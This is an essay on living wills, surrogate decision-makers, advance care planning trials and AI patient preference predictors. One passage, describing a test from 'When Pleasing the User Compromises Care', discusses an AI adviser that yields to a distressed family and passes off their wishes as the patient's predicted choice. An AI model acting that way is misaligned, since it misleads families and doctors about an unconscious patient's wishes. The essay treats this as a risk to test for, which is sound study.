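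A trial also requires people to stop a treatment that is already under way, which families and staff may find harder than never starting it. English law, however, allows an advance decision to refuse the continuation of a treatment as well as its start.

Before proposing a trial of treatment, doctors need to know whether the patient was refusing an outcome or the treatment itself. AB objected to a life of full-time care, so some weeks of treatment could help to establish whether he faced one. A Jehovah's Witness objects to the transfusion itself, so even a trial transfusion would do what she refused.

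### The woman with pneumonia

The woman with pneumonia is unconscious, so she cannot decide, and there is no time to wait until she can.

Her form is twelve years old, but in England its age alone would not make it invalid. The doctors should ask her son whether she ever withdrew it, signed a later document or talked as though she had changed her mind. If he knows of nothing like that, they can reasonably treat the form as valid, provided it meets the local formalities.

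Her infection is treatable, so the form's condition has not been met and the doctors should start the ventilator. As far as anyone can tell, doing so is also consistent with her purpose.

The doctors and her son could agree to review her progress after ten days. If her lungs and kidneys are failing by then, and the doctors expect her to die soon whatever they do, she is terminally ill. The form, which did not apply on the first night, would then apply and rule out the ventilator that is keeping her alive.

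Suppose instead that she is slowly improving but will probably never be strong enough to live alone. Her refusal still does not apply, because she is not terminally ill, and the doctors cannot learn from the form whether she would accept that life. Her son will have to work out what she would have chosen.

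## Leaving the decision to a person or to a predictive model

The woman's form does not cover a slow recovery, so her son must decide. She could have planned for this by appointing him as her proxy. At 62 she had to guess what her last illness would be, but he can ask the doctors what she has, how her lungs have responded to ten days on the ventilator and what her outlook is now. He can also change his decision if the outlook changes. This is the main reason why Fagerlin and Schneider exempted powers of attorney from their criticism of living wills.

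A proxy can use what he learns only if the patient leaves him free to depart from what she wrote or said. Most of the HELP and SUPPORT patients seemed willing to do this, since 71 and 78 percent, respectively, preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and physician. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, found that patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely to hand over the decision. This is surprising, because they had the most to lose if a relative panicked. Perhaps they expected their families and doctors to reach the same answer.

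Newer research supports this. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1 percent of patients wanted someone else to take responsibility for life-support decisions, and they named doctors as often as relatives. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that over half of patients preferred surrogates to decide, especially in Asian populations.

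Still, 22 to 29 percent of the American patients wanted doctors to follow the patient's own instructions. A son cannot tell from a list of refused treatments whether his mother would want this or would give him leeway, and he would wrong her if he guessed incorrectly. She has to write down which she wants, for instance by adding that he may depart from her instructions if he thinks she did not foresee what has happened.

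### How well relatives predict

Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient what she would want in several imagined illnesses, then asking her surrogate to guess her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, found an average accuracy of 68 percent, and later estimates are mostly close to 70 percent. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than relatives who became surrogates by default.

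Whether 68 percent is good depends on how much patients' choices differ. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 74.4 percent accepted admission to intensive care, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right about three-quarters of the time, with no knowledge of the individual patients. For artificial nutrition, 46.6 percent accepted, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for 53 percent.

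The tests also leave out the surrogate's main advantage, which is deciding when the situation is real. The patient and the surrogate both answer questions about a hypothetical illness, so the surrogate is scored as right when he guesses what the patient would have put in a living will. If a son thinks his mother would accept a ventilator and she has said she would not, he is scored as wrong, even if she would have accepted it when the time came. Surrogates may therefore do better at the bedside than in the tests, but they may also do worse because they are frightened and tired. Researchers can't check which is true, because by then the patient can't answer.

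### Why a living will helps strangers more than relatives

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) found that surrogates predicted a patient's choices no more accurately after reading the patient's living will, even if they also discussed it with the patient. The randomised trial enrolled 401 older outpatients, each with a surrogate of their own choice, and compared these surrogates with a group who made predictions without the document. In a related study, however, emergency doctors who had never met the patients did predict better with the document.

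The usual explanation is that relatives already know most of what a form could tell them, while a doctor who has just come on shift knows nothing about the patient, so even crude information helps. This is probably right but incomplete, because relatives still get almost a third of the answers wrong and so have plenty left to learn. They may interpret the form to fit what they already believe about the patient, or rely on their own judgement in situations it does not mention. The trial did not distinguish between these explanations.

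The result suggests writing a living will for a doctor who doesn't know the patient. A son is unlikely to learn much from the form, but an emergency doctor may have nothing else to go on until the son arrives.

### When surrogates choose for themselves

Surrogates may also substitute their own wishes for the patient's. Lauren Hersch Nicholas, a health economist, led an experiment on this, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 American adults each read about two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia. The researchers randomly varied details of each case, including what the patient's directive requested. The table gives the share of cases in which participants recommended life-sustaining treatment, according to Pieters in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*.

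| Patient's directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A written request for treatment raised the figure by 25 to 27 percentage points, so directives did influence participants. But participants still went against that request in 59 percent of the cases with dementia and 34 percent of the others. They went against a request for comfort care less often, in 8 percent of the cases with dementia and 14 percent of the others.

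*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that participants who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. The participants were members of the public reading about strangers, and they were not told how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive. A daughter deciding for her father would know more about the patient and have stronger feelings about the decision.

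An earlier experiment gave similar results. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found that people made choices that matched their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* adds that 68 percent recommended following a request for life-extending care when the patient had dementia, compared with 92 percent when the patient had only a physical impairment. These rates are far higher than the 41 and 66 percent in the newer experiment, so the figures evidently depend on how researchers describe the case.

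Nicholas suspects that people make wrong assumptions about life with dementia. But in the earlier experiment, people who had known someone with dementia were less willing to follow such a request (47 percent) than people who had not (74 percent), so greater familiarity may not close the gap. Nicholas and her co-authors recommend choosing a surrogate whose values match one's own, who may not be the closest relative.

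### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives correctly predict a patient's wishes about 68 percent of the time, a statistical model might do as well. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a model, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey thousands of people about what treatment they would want in various illnesses, record each person's age, sex and other characteristics, and calculate which characteristics go with which answers. When a patient arrives unconscious, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would return a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that the patient would accept a ventilator.

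*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version based on machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to build three models that predict who would want CPR if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, one used the kind of information found in health records, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent. The researchers tested the models on people whose answers they had not used to fit them, so the test is fair, but it covers only one question, about CPR.

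Predicting patients' wishes more accurately than their partners do, with demographic data alone, is less impressive than it sounds, because a partner who projects his own wishes can easily do worse than someone who always guesses the majority answer. The model has no wishes to project, but it gives the same answer for any two patients with the same recorded characteristics, however different they are. Its critics dislike this most.

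### From statistics to a model of one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, responds to that criticism. It proposes taking a large language model, an AI system trained to continue text, and training it further (fine-tuning it) on material from one patient, such as her emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Doctors would then describe her condition to the model and ask what she would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a later defence of the idea by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares the result to a "digital psychological twin". At the time, they had not finished or tested a full prototype.

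Other researchers have tested parts of the idea without fine-tuning a model on a patient's life. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a sample of people's choices between hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict further choices. It was right about 70 percent of the time. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. A follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, points out that the earlier data came from people with similar preferences. This matters because it is easier to predict what patients choose on average than how one patient differs from the rest.

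*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of a different medical decision, suggests that language models can miss exactly those differences. It gave models 20 of a person's judgements about which patient should receive a kidney, then tested whether they could predict that person's further judgements. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82 percent accuracy, so the examples contained enough information and the language models failed to use it. Choosing who gets a kidney is not the same as choosing one's own treatment, but the result is a warning against assuming that a model has learned a person's values just because its instructions include them.

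Tests of a predictor should also measure what surrogates do with its output. Suppose that researchers try one on 12 patients and their surrogates, with five questions about each patient, and get the following results. (The figures are invented.)

| Who predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surrogates alone | 55% |
| Surrogates shown the model's output | 60% |
| AI model alone | 80% |

Each patient accounts for more than 8 percentage points, so two or three unusual patients could change the result. If the 60 answers were independent, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 88 percent, and that of surrogates alone from about 42 to 67 percent. The real uncertainty would be greater, because five answers from one patient resemble each other. A 25-point gap between the model and the surrogates would justify a proper trial, but it would be much too early to conclude that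 models generally predict better than relatives, or that this one is right four times in five.

The difference between 55 and 60 percent is only three answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. But the surrogates would have scored 80 percent if they had copied the model, so they must often have overruled it, and mostly wrongly. Earp and colleagues intend their predictor to advise surrogates, so the patient depends on how accurate the surrogate is after seeing the prediction. The nurses in SUPPORT met the same difficulty when they put directives into charts and nothing changed.

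### Whether a language model is the right tool

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, objects that predicting the next word is a different task from predicting a medical choice. He points out that climate models also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable one to predict whether a patient wants CPR. He adds that a language model's answers can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, and that fine-tuning can change which wording works best. Two hospitals could build the predictor in different but reasonable ways and get opposite answers about the same patient.

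Earp and colleagues reply that these are questions for experiment, and that wording sways people too. Designers could combine the answers to many versions of a question, or let doctors use only prompts that have passed tests. The comparison with people is fair, given how far wording shifted older people's answers about the same intervention. The analogy with climate models is also weaker now that GPT-4 has reached 70 percent on treatment choices. But Earp and colleagues give too much weight to a study by Park and colleagues, in which models based on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy. That figure is relative to how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The models matched about 69 percent of people's original answers, and the people themselves matched about 81 percent.

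The problem of validating predictions is harder to fix. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, her judgment may differ from the one she would have made before her illness. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who still have capacity, including, where possible, people about to lose it. This allows a fair comparison with surrogates. It also means that a predictor would get a perfect score by forecasting exactly what the patient would have written in a living will, including her mistakes about CPR or life in a wheelchair.

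Another worry is that a model may misjudge patients with unusual views. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) puts the question as "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" The ethicists Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss model, warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that designers can adjust how strongly the patient's own material counts. Even so, high overall accuracy can hide frequent errors about patients with unusual views. Suppose that 80 percent of patients hold the common view, and that a model is right about roughly 90 percent of them but only about 20 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 76 percent, better than relatives achieve, but it is wrong about four in five of the patients outside the majority, who most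 need someone who knows them. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for these patients.

Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a system rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people easier to predict, as recommendation systems on video platforms may do. An unconscious patient has no preferences left to shape, so the danger arises earlier, while the person is still healthy. Some commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct. Like the pre-ticked boxes that shifted patients' choices on directive forms, the draft could create the preference it was meant to record.

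### Marchegiani's dilemma

Suppose a woman called Alice has no advance directive, and a car crash leaves her unconscious and brain-damaged. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) uses Alice's case to argue that a personalised predictor fails no matter what her files contain.

If Alice wrote to a close friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed and dependent on a machine, her family can read the message themselves. If they relied on a model to restate it, they would lose the date, the friend's name and the tone of the conversation. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a fluent answer. The answer will come from patterns in other people's writing, as the older statistical predictor's did, but her family may think it comes from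 her, particularly if it sounds like her.

Alice may also have left conflicting evidence. In Marchegiani's third version, she spent most of her life in a church that teaches that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often wrote about this. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend while repeating the old view to her family. A fine-tuned model would probably favour the old view because it appears most often, even though she no longer holds it.

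Marchegiani's alternative is a "patient preference retriever". It would search Alice's files for statements relevant to the decision and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment, each with its date, context and a link to the source. It would not give an answer. If the files contained no relevant statements, it would return nothing or something obviously irrelevant.

The retriever is clearly better for checking evidence, because a reader can see that a remark was a joke, whereas nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular email. But the dilemma doesn't adequately cover cases between a clear statement and no evidence at all. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators, yet have turned down two operations, left hospital early each time and complained for years about her brother's nursing home. None of these facts alone shows whether she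 would want a ventilator, but together they are informative, and statistical models are good at combining many weak clues.

Ditto's trial also gives reason to doubt that the retriever would help much. Relatives who read the patient's own statements, written specifically about medical treatment, predicted the patient's wishes no better than relatives who had not. There is little reason to expect old messages to help more. A retriever would probably help most when the reader is a doctor who has never met the patient.

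Marchegiani acknowledges that its other weakness is privacy. In the version with conflicting evidence, the retriever would show Alice's family the religious doubts she had carefully hidden from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. That would protect Alice's secret but slow an urgent decision.

The two designs could also be combined in a system that retrieves the patient's statements and then estimates her choice from them, citing each one it used so that her family could check the reasoning. If it found nothing relevant, it could give the figure for similar patients and label it as such. This would address much of Marchegiani's complaint about false authority, although no trial has compared such a system with the retriever alone.

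### Adviser or proxy

A proxy does more than predict what the patient would choose. The son can ask why his mother's kidneys are failing, notice that she is in pain, and object when a doctor skips over a choice. He also bears responsibility for the decision, which many surrogates find hard. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction based on the patient's own words would relieve some of that strain, though other ethicists doubt it. If the son follows a wrong prediction, he may feel no better than if he had guessed wrongly by himself, and he may feel worse if he overrules it.

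Earp and colleagues want the predictor to inform people's decisions in most cases, and do not propose it as a replacement for human judgement. The argument for giving it more weight is strongest for patients who have no surrogate, or none who knows them. Doctors deciding for such a patient cannot compare the prediction with the judgement of someone who knows the patient, and even a rough estimate of the patient's wishes may be a better guide than the habits of whoever is on duty. But these patients also have nobody to notice a bad prediction, so hospitals would need another check, such as an independent reviewer.

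An AI system that talks with the family might also give way to them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a way to test for this. A simulated patient or adult child asks a model for advice, with or without stating a preference for the worse of two options. In some versions the user stresses practical difficulties, appeals to beliefs about responsible care, or expresses fear or guilt. A human proxy can also give in to a distressed sister, but a model that did so would present the family's own wishes as a prediction about the patient.

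### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Annoni argues that following a predictor would not fully respect the patient's autonomy even if it were always right, because autonomy includes taking part in the decision. As Marchegiani describes Annoni's view, a preference has to come from "some specific act of self-determination". A woman who complains in an email about her brother's nursing home reveals an attitude, but she isn't deciding anything about her own care. Earp and colleagues reply that their predictor would at least draw on what the patient herself said and did, and so keep a connection to her values.

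Annoni seems right that a prediction is not the patient's act of self-determination, but this is a weaker objection to predictors than it may appear, because a relative's guess about an unconscious woman is not her act of self-determination either. Doctors still have to do something, and if she made no decision, guessing her preference correctly is better than guessing it wrongly. The argument does show why a directive should outrank a prediction when the two disagree. If a patient has refused a ventilator in writing and a model predicts a 75 percent chance that she would accept one, the prediction is evidence about her preference, and it should not override a decision she actually made.

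Consent matters because a patient who appoints a proxy is exercising self-determination, even if the proxy later guesses her wishes badly. She could authorise a predictive model in the same way, choosing which of her records it may use and whether her proxy may overrule it. Earp and colleagues favour asking for permission in advance wherever possible. But many people would never give it, just as many never write a directive, so the patients who most need a prediction would often not have agreed to one.

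Accuracy may also be the wrong aim for many patients. Puchalski and colleagues' patients had stated their preferences about resuscitation, but most still wanted their family and physician to decide. Some may have expected the decision to match their preferences, while others may have cared more about who decided than about what they chose. With a perfect predictor, doctors would know exactly what treatment the first group wanted, but using it to decide for the second group would disregard their deliberate choice to leave the decision to other people.

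## Preparing by conversation instead of by document

Patients who want a relative to decide for them can make that job easier by talking to the relative first. Maureen Stuart's father, who had advanced prostate cancer, wanted to die in his own bed with his family present. He would not discuss his other wishes or complete a directive, so she had to make the decisions about infections and fluids. Four years after his death she was still second-guessing them, as she told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Challenges and Opportunities of Advance Care Planning* (2021).

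Advance care planning aims to spare relatives this. In 2017, more than 50 experts agreed to define it as a process that helps adults "at any age or stage of health" to understand and share their values, goals and preferences for medical care (quoted in McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024, *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*). Someone who ticks the boxes of a living will without talking to anyone has hardly begun this process. A mother can do a good part of it by spending an evening telling her son what she fears, even if she signs nothing.

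In a conversation, the listener can ask what the speaker means. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a home visit to a fit older woman who immediately said she would never want to be "on machines". When her visitor asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she would probably get back to her usual self, her determined look disappeared. A form would have recorded her first answer, and an emergency doctor might have acted on it.

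### Respecting Choices

One of the best-known programmes, Respecting Choices, began in La Crosse, Wisconsin. It has three stages, called First Steps, Next Steps and Advanced Steps, which follow a person's health and readiness to talk, so a conversation with a healthy 50-year-old covers different ground from one with somebody who may die within the year. Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, describe a version for cancer patients that merged the first and last stages:

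1. A trained facilitator, usually a nurse, meets the patient in hospital or at home. The patient can bring the person who would speak for them.
2. Working from a script, the facilitator asks what the patient understands about the illness.
3. The patient talks about goals, values and beliefs.
4. They discuss future treatment and care. Where it is relevant, the facilitator hands over leaflets on CPR, ventilators and artificial feeding.
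5. The patient may fill in a form. It has open sections on living well, worries, beliefs and hopes, and structured ones on CPR, the aims of care and the preferred place of final care.
6. The patient can give copies to relatives and doctors, and can change the form later.

The conversations lasted 93 minutes on average. Facilitators trained for two days, and instructors checked recordings to see whether the facilitators had covered the script. The form comes near the end, so the patient has given her reasons before she reaches the box about CPR, and her representative may have heard them.

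### Leaving the decisions for later

In *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* (2010), the doctors Rebecca Sudore and Terri Fried proposed a larger change. They wanted planning to prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions when they arise, instead of trying to make those decisions years early. A healthy woman who doesn't know what illness she will face can still choose a proxy, work out what makes her life worth living, and learn what to ask a doctor.

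McMahan and colleagues include a script adapted from the proposal. The clinician asks whether there is anyone the patient trusts to decide for her, whether she has asked that person, and what they have talked about. Later, the clinician asks about serious illnesses she has seen in others, what went well or badly, and whether any state of health would be unacceptable to her. The clinician then asks how much leeway she gives her surrogate and doctors, specifically whether they may treat her wishes as a general guide or whether there are decisions she never wants changed, even if the doctors recommend it.

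The leeway question may be the most useful of these, because a one-sentence answer can settle how much someone else may decide, which a list of refused treatments leaves open. It also suits people with one fixed rule and many flexible wishes, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood but would leave everything else to her husband.

Sudore later built a website, PREPARE, which uses video stories to take people through similar steps without a facilitator. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial with 986 patients who had at least two chronic or serious illnesses. All received an easy-to-read directive, and about half also used the website. New planning documentation appeared in the records of 43 percent of the website group and 32 percent of the others. That is a decent gain for a cheap tool. Researchers count documents because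 it is easy, but this is an odd way to judge a programme meant to look beyond them.

Preparation also has gaps. Sudore herself says that 15 to 20 percent of people report having nobody they trust to make medical decisions. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger also cannot consult a conversation that nobody wrote down. McMahan and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record these conversations where colleagues can find them, but the record must then reach the doctor who needs it, which is a problem living wills also have.

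### Five and a half minutes

A conversation can reveal as little about a patient's wishes as a form. For *Opening the black box* (1998), James Tulsky and colleagues recorded 56 primary care doctors in North Carolina and Pennsylvania, each discussing advance directives with an established patient who was at least 65 or seriously ill. The discussions averaged 5.6 minutes, and doctors spoke for two-thirds of that time, leaving the patient less than two minutes.

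Ninety-one percent of the doctors described dire situations in which most people would refuse treatment, but only 48 percent asked about situations the patient could recover from. Fifty-five percent raised uncertain outcomes, usually in vague language. The doctors rarely explored the patient's values in detail. They did better on surrogates, whom 88 percent discussed along with the paperwork. The woman with pneumonia could have had a typical one of these talks and still signed the same form.

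The recordings give reason to doubt that telling busy doctors to "have the conversation" is enough. They are weaker evidence about programmes like Respecting Choices, whose facilitators talked with cancer patients for about 17 times as long.

### What the trials found

*The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial at a Melbourne hospital that randomised 309 medical inpatients aged 80 or over to usual care, or to usual care plus facilitated planning based on Respecting Choices. Among the 56 patients who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 86 percent of those in the planning group, compared with 30 percent in the usual-care group. Relatives of patients in the planning group also reported significantly less emotional trauma afterwards, according to Phend (2010).

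Those percentages represent 25 of 29 patients and 8 of 27, at a single hospital. The measure also favoured the programme, because it counted a usual-care patient as a failure if nobody had asked about her wishes, even if she received the care she would have wanted. Some of the gap therefore reflects only that the programme asked patients about their wishes. The finding about relatives does not have this flaw.

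Ten years later, the ACTION trial tested the cancer version of the programme on a much larger scale. Korfage and colleagues randomised hospitals instead of patients. They enrolled 1,117 people with advanced lung or bowel cancer at 23 hospitals in six European countries. After about 12 weeks, emotional functioning had fallen by 1.8 points in the planning group and by 0.8 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Symptoms, coping, satisfaction and shared decision-making did not differ either, and 16 percent of patients found the conversations distressing.

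More of the planning group did receive specialist palliative care (37 percent against 27). More also had a directive in their hospital file (10 percent against 3), though most still had none after an average of two hours of skilled conversation.

In the ACTION trial, 29 percent of the patients invited at the planning hospitals took part, compared with 56 percent at the others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trial is also a poor test of planning's original purpose, because it did not measure whether patients who later lost capacity received the care they wanted. Its questionnaires asked living patients how they felt, and most of them could presumably still decide for themselves.

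Nurses can make conversations about serious illness far more common. Alqaisi, Al-Ghabeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care*, report an analysis of a trial with 672 cancer patients, some of whom received nurse-led palliative care. In that group, 45.1 percent had a conversation about the end of life, compared with 14.8 percent of those receiving usual care, and 43.2 percent completed a directive, compared with 18.1 percent. These figures don't show whether the conversations changed the care patients received.

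Ordinary nursing homes are a harder setting. *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning Program* (Hickman, Stump and colleagues, 2025) reports on a programme that trained existing staff to lead planning, tested in a trial of 132 American homes. The trial was pragmatic, meaning that it tested the programme under everyday conditions and took its results from routine data. The published results concern residents with dementia. Over 12 months, the rate of hospital transfers in homes with the programme was 0.91 times the rate in the others, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 1.05, so the trial could not rule out that the programme had no effect.

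The staff had reached only 21 percent of those residents. If planning cut transfers by a fifth for everyone it reached, and those residents would otherwise have gone to hospital as often as the rest, the overall rate would have fallen by about 4 percent, far too little for this trial to detect. The trial is better evidence of what happens when an owner adds planning to the duties of nursing home staff than of what a good conversation does for a resident. Anyone thinking of paying for such a programme needs to know about both.

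Advance care planning programmes show better results when trials measure how well they prepare patients and surrogates. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, a 2024 trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates, health workers at dialysis centres led the planning. Afterwards, the pairs agreed more often about the goals of end-of-life care, and the patients felt less torn about their decisions. Among surrogates whose patient had died, those in the planning group were less anxious but had about as much depression and post-traumatic distress as the others.

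Videos also change what people say they want. Zhong and colleagues pooled four randomised trials of video decision aids about dementia care and found that the odds of choosing comfort care were 3.8 times as high with the video. If 40 percent of people would choose comfort care without the video, about 72 percent would choose it with the video. It is unclear whether medical orders reflected these choices. The odds of having an order against hospital admission were 1.6 times as high with the video, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 3.7.

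### The dispute of 2021

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), three prominent specialists, Morrison, Meier and Arnold, argued that planning does not improve end-of-life care and that clinicians should try something else. They cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews, a newer review of high-quality studies, and five large trials, including ACTION. They wrote that planning did not make care more likely to match patients' goals in any of these.

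Their explanation resembles Fagerlin and Schneider's account of living wills, but has eight steps instead of five conditions. Among other things, patients must be able to say what they value, clinicians must draw it out of them, surrogates must follow it, and finally the health system must pay for the care the patient wants. If each step independently succeeded 90 percent of the time, all eight would succeed 43 percent of the time.

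They also think promoting planning does harm, because it uses up money and attention and because a document can replace a conversation that should happen now. Morrison said in The ASCO Post's *Is Advance Care Planning of Any Value?* (2022) that overwhelmed staff in the first COVID-19 surge too often treated patients' documents as a "roadmap" for a treatment decision. He also called it a "false promise" to assure patients that their care will follow their recorded wishes.

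Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling replied in the same journal. They argue, as McMahan and colleagues do at more length, that the older research grouped forms with conversations and judged both by the wrong outcomes. In their view, nobody should expect a talk about values to lower hospital use across a health system as troubled as the American one. They think researchers should study whether patients and surrogates feel prepared, and how surrogates fare afterwards.

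Oddly, both sides rely on the same review. McMahan, Sudore and a colleague had examined 69 studies from the previous decade, nearly all of high quality, and counted how often each kind of outcome favoured planning. Sudore gave these figures in a 2020 interview on the GeriPal podcast with Eric Widera and Alex Smith:

| Outcome | Share of results that favoured planning |
|---|---|
| Patients' readiness and actions, such as talking to family | 70% to over 80% |
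| Agreement between patients and their surrogates or clinicians | 88% |
| Satisfaction with communication | 100% |
| Distress and burden among surrogates | 100% |
| Goal-concordant care | about 10% |

Morrison and colleagues cite the last row, and Sudore's side prefers the others. Neither misreports the review, but a count of favourable results is a crude summary because it gives a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one. Many of the findings on surrogates were secondary outcomes, and when a trial measures a dozen things, one or two will often improve by chance. The later dialysis trial is a useful check on that perfect score, and one of its three measures of bereaved surrogates' distress improved.

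Morrison and colleagues also overreach in describing all five of their large trials as comparing planning with usual care. One of them, with 515 seriously ill patients, compared versions of a directive form with different options selected in advance, so it tested the form's design. Another tested videos in 360 nursing homes. Sudore blames that trial's failure on homes not carrying out the programme as designed. This is a reasonable defence of the idea of planning, but a weaker defence of planning as a policy, because residents can't benefit from a video their home never shows.

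### Why nobody can easily tell whether care matched the patient's goals

Goal-concordant care is treatment that matches the patient's goals and preferences. To measure it, a researcher must know what the patient wanted at the time of treatment, what treatment she received, and whether it served her wishes. By then she often cannot speak, so researchers usually compare an old statement in her record with the care that followed.

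McMahan and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. The patient may have adapted to a disability she once thought intolerable. She may want something no treatment can provide, such as a cure for an incurable disease. Or her goals may conflict, as when a treatment prolongs her life but makes it miserable.

In the same podcast interview, Ryan McMahan described a patient with an order against resuscitation and breathing tubes. Her family had asked what she would want if she caught COVID-19, and she had said she would try a ventilator. She did catch it, and doctors put her on one. When her other organs began to fail, her family told the doctors that this went beyond what she had in mind, and they switched to comfort care. She died in intensive care. A researcher who had only her chart would see that she was given a breathing tube despite an order against it, and would count the case as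 a failure of planning. McMahan thinks planning allowed the family to follow her wishes, and on these facts he is right.

Errors like this hide real benefits. Suppose that planning raises the share of patients whose care matches their goals from 60 to 75 percent, but that reviewers reading the charts misjudge three patients in ten, whether or not their care matched their goals. The reviewers will report 54 and 60 percent. A trial would need about 150 patients in each group to detect the true difference reliably, but more than 1,000 to detect the reported one. The lack of favourable results on this outcome is therefore weaker evidence against planning than Morrison and colleagues suggest.

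If charts cannot show whether care matched patients' goals, they cannot show that planning works either, and the Melbourne figures become less convincing too. Hospital use is easy to count, and it has mostly stayed the same. McMahan and colleagues answer that hospital use is not a patient-centred outcome, which is fair, since some patients want more treatment. But Hickman, one of McMahan's two co-authors, chose hospital transfers as the main outcome of her own nursing home trial.

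Instead of relying on the chart, researchers can ask patients or their families whether care matched the patient's wishes. McMahan and colleagues report that, among patients who could still speak for themselves, PREPARE increased by 50 percent the number who said they were getting the care they preferred. But these patients could still accept or refuse treatment, so their answers are weak evidence of what happens after someone loses capacity. The US Department of Veterans Affairs asks families after the death in its Bereaved Family Survey, where planning is associated with relatives saying that care matched the patient's wishes. However, relatives who made the decisions are in effect judging their own choices, as they were in Silveira's survey.

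Sudore asks why relatives would have less grief and trauma if things had gone badly for the patient. Perhaps a son who feels sure he did what his mother wanted will grieve more easily, even if he was mistaken. Fagerlin and Schneider had already found that surrogates' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The relief is still real, and patients often say that sparing their families is a main reason for planning.

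Morrison and colleagues want health systems to ask patients whether they felt "heard and understood", and they praise the veterans' survey of bereaved families. They do not propose a better way to read charts. Both sides have moved towards measuring people's experience of care, and on such measures planning looks better than it did in the 2021 article. Arnold replies that advocates originally promoted planning as a way to make care match patients' goals. "The argument can change, that's okay with me," he said, but if the purpose is now to help surrogates, advocates have to show that this benefit is worth the cost.

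### Where the two sides agree

Arnold said this in a 2022 debate with Morrison, Sudore and Hickman, which Widera and Smith also hosted. The four agreed that naming a surrogate is worthwhile, though Arnold would put less effort into it with healthy young people. They also agreed that everyone with a serious illness and everyone in a nursing home should be offered a conversation about values and goals. Morrison and Hickman both thought it wrong to press a POLST on everybody over 65.

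They also agreed that naming a surrogate on a form is only a start. Sudore said surrogates often arrive at a meeting in intensive care unaware that the patient had chosen them. Arnold pointed out that most families decide together, because they still want to share holidays after the death, and that a doctor who speaks only to the named surrogate puts unfair pressure on that person. But shared authority can end in deadlock. Until 2018, Indiana law gave all close relatives an equal say when the patient had appointed nobody, and Hickman recalled that this could put up to 20 people in a room with no way to settle a disagreement. A patient can guard against both problems by naming one person to make the final decision and telling the others what she told that person.

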